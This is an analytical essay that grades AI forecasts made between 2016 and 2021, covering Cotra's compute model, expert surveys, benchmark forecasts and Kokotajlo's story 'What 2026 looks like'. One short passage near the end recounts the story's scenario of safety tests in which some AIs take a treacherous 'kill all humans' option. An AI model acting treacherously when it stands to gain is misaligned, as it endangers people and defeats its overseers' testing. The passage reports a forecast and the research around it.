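Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They took six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which means the compute required halved about every 16 months.

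A halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 68 percent a year, so the study accounts for only part of the error. The rest came from Cotra, who slowed the rate further. She reasoned that large groups of researchers can work directly on image classification, a narrow task with a clear score, whereas nobody could directly optimise a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Her argument was sensible, but it led her to adjust the rate in the wrong direction. Alexander reports that later research found measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones. By 2020 matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already made most of the gains that took little effort. Measured in halvings per year, roughly 70 percent of the shortfall came from the study and 30 percent from Cotra's adjustment.

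She also capped the total gain from better methods, a limit that Alexander's account leaves out. For the medium-horizon anchor, better methods could cut the requirement at most a thousandfold, from $3 \times 10^{34}$ to $3 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP. At her rate of one halving every two years, the requirement would reach that minimum in 2040. But at her projected prices, 100 billion dollars would buy only about $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP that year, so developers would still have to wait for more money and chips. If she had used the correct rate of threefold a year and kept the cap, the requirement would have reached its minimum by about the end of 2026, but the date for this anchor would hardly have changed.

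Alexander concluded that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close, but that therefore holds only if the ceilings are removed too. The ceilings may also explain a line in the dialogue Yudkowsky wrote against the report. According to Alexander's 2022 review of the dispute, Yudkowsky's imagined spokesman for Open Philanthropy defends the model by saying it isn't very sensitive to algorithmic progress, which was largely true with the ceilings in place.

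### The argument over the method

In a dialogue published in late 2021, Yudkowsky objected, in Alexander's summary, that people had kept producing estimates of this kind from biology and "It's never worked". He argued that evolution and engineers search for designs so differently that the computation one needed is no guide to how much the other will need. He also expected a new paradigm to invalidate the estimates. By analogy, nobody in 1900 could have built a working aeroplane by spending more, but by 1920 building one was routine.

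In 2026 Alexander judged that no such paradigm had arrived. He acknowledged a change in 2024, when developers began giving models more compute at the time of use, but thought it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. A critic on LessWrong disagreed. GPT-5 used an estimated two to three times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before, yet progress sped up. On this view, much of the gain came from outside the quantity Cotra was tracking. The flat pretraining losses of 2023 to 2025 support this view.

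Cotra's report described something close to the reasoning models that arrived in 2024, so their arrival doesn't show that Yudkowsky's new paradigm had come. Among the ways to shorten the horizon, the report lists training a model on the short steps of explicit verbal reasoning and chaining many of them together to reach a complex decision. Cotra thought tactics of this sort were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020, so her date for them was too late, like the other dates.

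Another of Yudkowsky's arguments has held up better. He argued that if deep learning wasn't going to succeed until the 2050s, people would have decades to find a faster method and probably would, so the date should be earlier than Cotra's. Alexander grants that this was basically right. But Yudkowsky gave no date of his own and said that timing was hard, so he can get credit only for arguing that Cotra's date was too late.

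Nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model can depend on one or two inputs. He thought the decisive one was Moore's law, because if chips keep improving for long enough, even a rerun of evolution eventually becomes affordable. Alexander was never convinced, because every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor strikes. Nostalgebraist had added, almost in passing, that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". That remark has held up very well. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who correctly expected faster algorithmic progress, pointed out in 2022 that Cotra had entered chip-price trends and algorithmic progress as fixed values instead of ranges. The model's stated uncertainty was therefore too narrow.

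The anchors attracted the most ridicule, especially the nematodes. Alexander replies that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium horizon barely changes the estimate. (His article counts five anchors and puts evolution at $10^{45}$ FLOP, whereas Cotra has six and puts it at $10^{41}$.) The LessWrong rejoinder compares this to an economist whose growth forecast gives a tenth of its weight to the Second Coming and a tenth to helpful aliens. The two might cancel, but nobody would trust the remaining 80 percent. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of about two, because five such errors typically compound to a factor of four or five. It fails if one guess is unrelated to the quantity it is meant to estimate. The economist David Roodman had already criticized the draft in April 2020, mainly for its "ecumenical" approach, in *Roodman's thoughts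 on biological anchors*.

The cancelling does keep the arithmetic sound, but it also means that the variety of anchors added little to the median. The median rested mostly on the judgement that the model would be somewhat larger than a brain and would learn from tasks that take hours. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who admired the framework, changed the inputs to match his own views soon after the report came out and, as he remembers it, got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well, the intuition must come before the calculation. Kokotajlo said that working through the model had changed his intuitions.

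### Was 2050 a respectable answer?

A reader commenting on Alexander's 2026 article suggested that social pressure might have more or less settled Cotra's answer in advance, so that if she had got algorithmic progress right, another input would have shifted to keep the date sounding reasonable. He was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceit. As evidence, he noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed it largely to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

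Alexander answered that the suspicion had seemed less plausible the more he looked into it. Hernandez and Brown had done almost the only usable study of algorithmic progress, so Cotra had little freedom in choosing that rate, and even rounding their figure up would have left the forecast far too late. The reader replied that her 2022 revision made about five changes, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so there had evidently been other ways to reach an earlier date.

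The report's choices moved the date in both directions. The slower algorithmic rate, the ceilings and the reduced weight on cheap training runs all pushed it later. The billion-dollar run, which must have sounded extravagant at the time, pushed it earlier. Cotra also published her spreadsheet and named her weakest input, which someone protecting a conclusion would be unlikely to do, though she could still have been unconsciously biased. That suspicion is almost impossible to test on a single forecast. It would be easier to test across many, by checking whether forecasters' errors lean towards what their colleagues already believed.

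### The grade

Cotra got the direction right in expecting developers to spend far more on training and AI to become much more capable as a result.

The forecast was also mostly right that compute and better methods would drive progress, and effective compute has remained a workable measure of both. Forecasters have largely kept Cotra's framework but replaced its biological anchors. The AI Futures Project, for example, uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete to set the compute requirement for an AI that can take over a company's coding. Nobody knows yet whether brains or evolution are any guide to the requirement for TAI, because nobody has built it.

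Cotra's forecast of spending in 2025 was within a factor of three of the actual figure, and her forecast of chip prices was about right. But her estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress and its ceiling were both far too low.

The forecast's timing can't be fully graded until TAI arrives, and the world economy is growing nowhere near 30 percent a year. Alexander puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, which would make the median of 2050 a few years to more than twenty years too late. Karnofsky argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was never meant to name a year. The looser claim that TAI is more likely than not this century may well hold. But a reader in 2020 who planned around the median would have expected thirty years to prepare, and would have put the chance of TAI by 2030 at about one in twelve.

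## Expert surveys and benchmark forecasts, 2016 to 2021

Cotra's date came from one researcher's model, whose weakest inputs were her own judgements. Another way to forecast AI is to ask many people and combine their answers. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers asked AI experts and professional forecasters for predictions, many of which can now be checked.

### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Grace and her colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers in May and June 2016, and 352 of them (21 percent) responded. The survey covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to.

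Each respondent saw four randomly chosen milestones. Half gave the number of years until each milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that each milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. These are logically two ways of asking for the same thing.

The survey also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave it a 50 percent chance within 45 years. Some respondents were instead asked about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then about when machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply. Their forecast gave that a 50 percent chance within 122 years. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so the second milestone can't come after the first, yet the forecasts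 put it 77 years later.

Part of that gap comes from the way the paper combined the answers, but most of it also appears in the plain medians. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives these as 40 years for all tasks and 90 years for all jobs. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10 percent for all tasks and 0.01 percent for all jobs. The forecasts also differed depending on whether people gave a year or a probability. People who named a year put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence 40 years away, but people who gave a probability for 40 years said 30 percent.

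Grace and colleagues averaged the answers to the two forms of question, because earlier research gave no clear guidance on which was more accurate. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74 years. Seniority and citations made no difference. If the answers had rested mainly on technical knowledge, one would expect seniority and citations to matter more than where respondents had studied. A later survey in the series, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), treats the effects of question wording as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy, but still considers AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

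### How the milestones turned out

The milestones are easier to grade than the distant dates. The table gives the median answer of the people who named a year, the paper's combined forecast from both forms of question, and the outcome. The outcomes come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), except in the last row.

| Milestone | Median year named | Combined forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
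| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Answer easily googled questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2023 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a person | 2026 | 2024 | 2022 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2024 | 2021 |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2019 | Not by 2023 |
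| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021–22 | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2059 | Partly, by 2026 |

Alexander counted six milestones that came later than the median forecast and six that came earlier, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". His best example is the history essay, which he says the panel of 352 experts dated exactly. But only 42 respondents saw that question, roughly half of them named a year, and the combined forecast was three years too late. The outcome is also disputable. Levermore (2023), who graded the same list for AI Impacts in February, judged that AI hadn't yet met the essay milestone.

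Levermore found that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened; the experts had expected about nine by then. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for their forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and saying 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The experts would have scored worse if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner or 1.5 times later.

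So the experts were about right on the overall pace. Levermore also thought they had some idea of which areas would move fastest, because shuffling their forecasts among the milestones gave a worse score, 0.31. A harder comparison is with someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which ones. That person could have given every milestone the same 28 percent chance and scored about 0.22. The experts barely beat that, although Levermore's method of rounding their probabilities down made their score slightly worse.

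In his table, the experts gave eight milestones at least an even chance, and four of those happened. The four that did not were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and laundry. Of the 24 milestones they thought less likely, six happened, and five of those involved language, speech or code. The experts had expected games and household robots to come before fluent writing. The game milestones may have been missed partly because laboratories weren't interested in them. The survey asked what a laboratory could do if it chose to, but a grader can see only what laboratories did.

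The experts' largest error was in mathematics. In mid-January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months the forecaster judged the prediction wrong, though the case was more ambiguous on a closer look. The Navier–Stokes solution followed in September. People had posed that problem, so solving it doesn't meet the milestone's requirement to find the theorems, but the experts' forecast for proving them was still about three decades too late. They also didn't expect AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest, until 2050.

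When the survey was repeated in 2022, the results made the good overall score look more like luck. Alexander reports that the new panel expected AI to master poker in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019. The panel also forecast that five milestones would take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT met them three months after the survey. He suspects that people choose a number of years based on how hard a task sounds, regardless of when they are asked. In 2016 that habit happened to give roughly the right dates.

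### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from people with more forecasting practice through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. He asked them to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition math problems that his group had just released. The best system at the time scored 6.9 percent on MATH.

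| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above it |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside |
| Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside |

The forecasters expected MATH scores to rise by about 6 points in the first year, but scores rose by 43. Their forecast for 2025 had a median of 52 percent and a range of roughly 40 to 60. Steinhardt thought this surprisingly high when he first saw it. By the start of 2025 the best score was 94.8 percent, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (Barnett 2021). That was almost 35 points above the top of the range, six months before the forecast's target date.

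The forecasters may have done poorly because the average prize was about 20 dollars per question and the platform limited how wide an interval they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about 2,500 dollars to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which worked without those limits. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that scores would pass 50 percent by 2026.

Chance affected the size of the miss. Google's Minerva, the model that scored 50.3 percent, came out on June 30, 2022, the day the forecast was due. The best score until then was about 7 percent, so the forecast would have looked too optimistic had it been due a day earlier, though it would still have failed the following year.

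Differences in training and effort help explain the jump. Google had trained Minerva further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, whereas the 2021 scores came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, with little effort to improve their performance. Low scores are weak evidence that a benchmark is hard when hardly anyone has tried to do well on it. The best score on an earlier benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of its release. A forecaster who had looked at how scores on other new benchmarks changed would have allowed for a large jump, even without knowing how it would happen.

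Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. Metaculus, a website that combines many users' forecasts, did about as well, while Hypermind's forecast for the MMLU score was again far too low. Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecasts, which few forecasters do. He had identified most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

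### Extending the curves instead

Lukas Finnveden had tried to do without judgement as far as possible. In Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), he took the scores of the eight models of different sizes in the GPT-3 paper and grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories. He rescaled each score so that guessing counted as 0 and the best achievable result as 1:

$\text{rescaled score} = \dfrac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{maximum} - \text{chance}}$

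A model that gets 62.5 percent on a four-option test with a maximum of 100 therefore scores 0.5. He plotted these scores against the logarithm of each model's loss, fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves, and used the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to calculate how much compute each further fall in loss would take. He used loss because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text, which favored the small models, so plotting against size would have understated the gains from larger models.

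Finnveden concluded that nearly perfect scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing around a billion dollars in 2020 prices. He thought five or six orders of magnitude would more likely than not be enough. Better methods and cheaper chips might lower the cost of that much compute to between 1 and 10 billion dollars within a decade.

The first check came in April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden found that PaLM's average was "amusingly right-on-trend", with some categories above the curve and others below. He warned against reading much into this, because two years of better methods should have lifted PaLM above a curve fitted to GPT-3. Two errors may therefore have cancelled out. A year later, GPT-4's average was also on trend for the four of these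 benchmarks for which OpenAI had published scores.

Finnveden's curves didn't cover MATH or MMLU, and they probably wouldn't have predicted Minerva's results. In the GPT-3 data, arithmetic scores stayed flat through the smaller models and then rose sharply. Finnveden chose not to fit a straight line to them, and noted that it is rarely possible to tell from noisy data when an S-curve will turn. MATH scores, at 6.9 percent, were still on the flat part of the curve. The Hypermind forecasters predicted 12.7 percent for 2022, which was slightly better than assuming no change. MMLU would have provided more useful data for fitting a curve, because GPT-3 already scored well above chance.

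Extrapolating a trend, where one exists, seems to improve forecasts. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage graded his own predictions in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage 2018) and got a Brier score of 0.22. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate numbers, and worse where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a sense that a field was "hot".

### The 2022 tournament

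The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament falls just after this report's cut-off, but it compares experts with superforecasters on the same questions. The superforecasters underestimated the cost of training runs by more than a factor of ten. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part and that forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

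By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and four of these concerned what AI systems could do. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability that each group had assigned to the result that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
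| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though even they gave the olympiad result, which came in July 2025, less than a one in eleven chance. The averages deserve some caution because all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to miss all four, so the misses are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

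Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and energy, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

The institute points out that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) explains why such results can mislead. Suppose a pandemic has a 2 percent chance of starting each year. Until one starts, a forecaster who correctly says 2 percent will have a worse record than one who says zero.

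To learn whose views on distant risks to trust, the institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, so the tournament has so far given little reason to prefer either side's view of the long run.

### Where forecasters expected too much

The same superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that direct air capture plants would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. The experts' median was 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. General caution about technology therefore can't explain why they underestimated AI.

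Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but users underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators. Some of the questions were poor measures of AI progress, such as those about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

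Metaculus was also less accurate on these questions than on others. Its average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions with numerical answers (higher is better). *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*, the site's own review of 152 AI questions, found that the site's forecasts still clearly beat naive baselines.

Forecasters tended to underestimate progress on written tests with a clear score, and to overestimate progress in robotics and reliability under attack, as well as some measures of activity around AI. Steinhardt's benchmark of altered images fits this pattern, as the only one of his four on which progress fell short of the forecast.

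### The grade

| | Human judgement | Fitted trends |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Right overall, wrong about which skills would come first | Right |
| Mechanism | Mostly missing | Partly right |
| Size | Far too low on MATH, too low on MMLU | About right on average, untested on MATH |
| Timing | Good overall to 2023, decades late on mathematics | Missing |

The median respondent to the 2016 survey thought AI would have made half as much progress over the previous decade if computing had become only 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times, or if algorithms had improved half as much. Giving hardware as much weight as ideas looks sensible now, but the survey didn't connect these views to the predicted dates, so they deserve little credit as the reasoning behind the forecasts. The date for high-level machine intelligence, around 2061, can't be graded yet, and it would be hard to credit even if it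 came true, because the forecast moves by decades when the question changes.

Finnveden's trends are rated "partly right" for mechanism because scores rose as loss fell through GPT-4, but much of the later progress came from training and reasoning methods that loss doesn't measure. They have no rating for timing because he tied scores to compute, so a reader who wanted a year also had to forecast spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. His curves also covered only tests on which GPT-3 had already made some progress, while the human forecasters addressed the harder questions.

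## A 2021 story about the years to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, the same month Steinhardt commissioned his benchmark forecasts and fifteen months before ChatGPT was released. Kokotajlo, whose version of Cotra's model had given a median of around 2030, wrote it as a history of AI from 2022 to 2026, as if those years had already happened. It covers training runs and chip factories, but also elections, propaganda and what chatbots would say about their own feelings.

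One person wrote the story's technical and social forecasts at the same time, so any difference in their accuracy isn't due to a difference between forecasters.

### One year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote the story for a workshop he had organised. He explained in *Vignettes workshop* (2021) that participants would write plausible histories of the future, then read each other's and attack the implausible parts, such as a point where the US government would surely have stepped in. For his own story, he wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 to follow from it, and continued year by year. Working forwards removes the temptation to arrange events to suit a planned ending, as most authors do, but it also lets an early mistake affect every later chapter.

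A story like this is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it made 35 independent claims, each 90 percent likely to come true, the chance of all of them coming true would be about 2.5 percent. Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story, and he admitted he had sometimes kept an implausible event because he couldn't think of a better one.

He thought the exercise was worth it because people who argue about "fast" or "slow" progress often mean different things, and a story with dates shows what each of them means. Writing one also raises questions that nobody has asked yet. He told Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk*, in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), that he had wondered how chatbots would describe themselves only because he had reached the point in the story where it mattered.

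He also challenged anyone who held the story's errors against him to produce their own story from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. Hardly anyone can, so the story has no baseline for comparison. It is also the only story from the workshop that became famous, and judging a method by its famous successes makes it look more reliable than it is.

### An hour of grading

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a LessWrong user graded the story's chapters for 2022 to 2024. The user found 33 predictions, added two that an OpenAI model had spotted, and scored all 35 on the Arb scale.

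| Chapter | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Average correctness (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The post's printed totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong don't match its yearly rows, so the bottom row of the table gives the sums of those rows instead. The printed average for correctness, 1.43, is also a little higher than the rows allow. Smartness, which is correctness multiplied by difficulty, averaged 3.37. Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness, but his predictions were for an average of 36 years ahead.

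The claims that earned the points had an average difficulty of about 2.4 (3.37 divided by 1.43), which is between what most experts already expected and a guess in line with the trend. Kokotajlo has recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI thought the story was about right when it came out. Much of his achievement may have been knowing what well-informed people expected, working out the consequences and publishing them with dates.

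The grader spent about an hour on the task and relied mostly on intuition. To check the prediction about the largest training run of 2024, the grader first cited a model trained with less than a tenth of the predicted compute, until a reader suggested a better match. The story also predicted that growth in chatbot users would slow in 2024 because most of the likely users had already signed up. The grader singled this out as a poor prediction, but another reader thought it was "completely on the money".

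### Models and money

Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train anything substantially bigger in 2024 than in 2023, so the largest training run would use about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, used exactly that much. Its estimates for the big models of 2024 are slightly lower, at $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ for both GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 and $3.0 \times 10^{25}$ for xAI's Grok-2. Collier thought developers did train some bigger models that year. Epoch AI's figures don't support her, though it infers some of them from benchmark scores, a method typically off by a factor of about two. The plateau had ended by February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, which had used about nine times the compute in Kokotajlo's forecast.

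He also expected AI companies to earn enough in 2023 to recoup their training costs within a year or so. Collier notes that training a leading model then cost over $100 million and that OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion by the end of the year. The forecast was easier to meet than it sounds because it left out salaries and the cost of running the models. Still, few people in 2021 expected chatbots to earn that much.

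The best part of the story is its account of how language models would become agents. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be. Developers can turn a model that predicts text into a chatbot by training it to write. The chatbot can then write notes to itself before answering, which researchers now call chain of thought. After that, several copies can hand each other work and check the results. He called these arrangements "bureaucracies", and in his chapter for 2025, developers care less about making models bigger than about running them longer in well-designed bureaucracies. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and systems of cooperating agents followed. Kokotajlo predicted these developments without extending a curve, though he said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

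Kokotajlo was right that running models for longer would become a main source of progress, but partly wrong that it would replace scale. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, ten times Kokotajlo's figure for 2024. But Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

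Kokotajlo badly underestimated one technical number, which neither the 2025 grading nor the interview covers. He sped up Cotra's rates of improvement by about half and concluded that pretraining a giant model in 2025 would take a tenth as much compute as in 2020. The compute needed actually fell about threefold a year, a rate that *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) also gives, so over five years it fell about 240-fold. He was right to speed up Cotra's rates, but his estimate of the saving was still about 24 times too low. This may be one reason the grader found his predictions too pessimistic about capabilities.

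### Factories, propaganda and games

In the chapter for 2024, the chip shortage eases because manufacturers have had time to build "lots of new fabs" (chip factories). The grader counted seven fabs that opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier adds that the shortage got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

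Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Demand rose even faster. In the story, excitement about chatbots fades in 2024, so Kokotajlo probably underestimated demand as well as construction times.

Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo called this a myth. He said he had expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 and the real number was in the billions, so he had, if anything, underestimated how far AI would spread. He is right about the direction of that error, since more than a billion people use AI. But Collier had asked about building things, and a person can start using a chatbot without anyone having to build something first. Two of the story's predictions bear on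 her question. The one about chip factories was wrong, but the chapter for 2023 correctly described self-driving cars and drone deliveries as still a distant prospect.

The story was most wrong about propaganda. In it, Russia and other states use language models to flood social media by 2024. Political campaigns train models on opinion polls to identify which articles push readers towards a given view. News feeds and chatbots gently steer their users. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, and most people stay inside one of them. Mormons have built a "Christian Coalition" network with its own email program and payment system.

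Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that the predicted rise in AI propaganda had "failed to materialize". He was working with Kokotajlo at the time, so he had no reason to be harsh. Kokotajlo agrees that he basically got this prediction wrong, and he was far from alone. Collier recalls that many of the bold predictions about AI in 2021 concerned misinformation.

Kokotajlo's usual explanation is that governments, parties and companies were slower to misuse the technology than he had feared, but he told Collier that he now doubts this. He offered another explanation. In 2021 many technology companies openly leaned left and used their moderation rules to influence debate, and he assumed that they would hand this work to AI and that the right would respond by building its own networks. But the practice went out of fashion, and some of the companies switched sides.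 Kokotajlo had described the whole development as a "natural" extension of trends that had run for years, but it depended on the attitudes of a few executives, which can change in a year. Gwern made a similar mistake when he treated the big companies' fear of bad publicity as permanent.

There were technical obstacles too. To train a model to change people's minds, a developer has to measure changes in readers' opinions quickly enough to use the results in training. Collier argues that people rarely change their core political beliefs anyway. She also thinks developers have found it hard to give models a partisan slant, citing xAI's limited success with Grok.

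Nobody outside the bot farms and the platforms knows how much effect automated propaganda has, and neither group publishes much. Kokotajlo thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted or close to zero. One reader of the interview argued that he had been right, because flattering chatbots and feeds designed to hold attention shape opinion less visibly. But the story was about organised campaigns and separate networks, and the strict rule for vague claims excludes broader readings supplied afterwards, so this doesn't count as a hit.

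The forecast of a split internet held up slightly better. Elon Musk bought Twitter, Donald Trump founded Truth Social, and some left-wing users moved to Bluesky. But many others stayed on Twitter, and as Kokotajlo concedes, the new networks "didn't need the technological push". There was also no visible role for the story's mechanism, in which AI censorship is so expensive to build that smaller groups have to adopt a large company's system and its politics.

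The last big miss concerns games. In the story, AI reaches expert level at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025. Developers then train language models on many more games to produce capable agents. Meta's Cicero was already playing Diplomacy well in 2022, though Kokotajlo recalls that it matched people only while they didn't know they were facing an AI. The agents of 2025 came from reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and web research.

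He had also expected AI companions that play video games with their users. Playing most video games requires a model to process a constant stream of images, which is very expensive, and a ChatGPT that could play Minecraft wouldn't earn OpenAI much more. "I should have done more napkin math about the business side", he told Collier. There was a clue in 2021, since Epoch AI's list of the largest training runs contains no game-playing models after AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017. As of late November 2026, an AI that could beat any game on the Steam store was still a prediction for 2027, made by the researcher Ege Erdil in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). A short structural analysis would have caught this error, because it was about costs and revenue.

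### The chapters for 2025 and 2026

The grading done in 2025 stopped before the last two chapters. Besides Diplomacy and bureaucracies, the chapter for 2025 has a good passage about safety research. Researchers set traps in which an AI can gain by treachery, and some of the AIs press a button to "kill all humans". The public shrugs, because other researchers can get the same models to say almost anything, including that Islam is true. Collier says that such confusing experiments, and arguments about them, were common in 2025. A smaller prediction, that a popular LessWrong post would turn out to be mostly AI-written, failed, since neither she nor Kokotajlo could remember one.

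The chapter for 2026 opens with the arrival of useful AI assistants. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) said in April that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Kokotajlo was hardly a neutral judge of his own prediction, but *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) supports him with Epoch AI data, reporting in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. In practice, the first assistants to become really valuable wrote software. The story mentions one that builds a personal website, but most of its examples are everyday requests, such as ordering toothpaste.

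Kokotajlo was also right that people would invest heavily in AI and chip factories in 2026 and that world economic growth would not visibly accelerate. In his story, a new chip shortage begins that year, but the actual shortage in 2026 was a continuation of the old one.

Kokotajlo predicted that people would constantly ask chatbots about their feelings, and that companies would adjust the training whenever an answer embarrassed them. Both happened. He also expected competition to favour chatbots that talk about pain, pleasure and an unjust system, because users would find flat denials boring. Companies did move away from the early stock answer that a language model has no feelings, but in different directions. Anthropic wrote a long constitution for Claude's character, while Kokotajlo says OpenAI presents its model more as a tool. Collier thinks Anthropic and xAI made their choices out of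 conviction. Kokotajlo accepts that he probably gave market forces too much weight.

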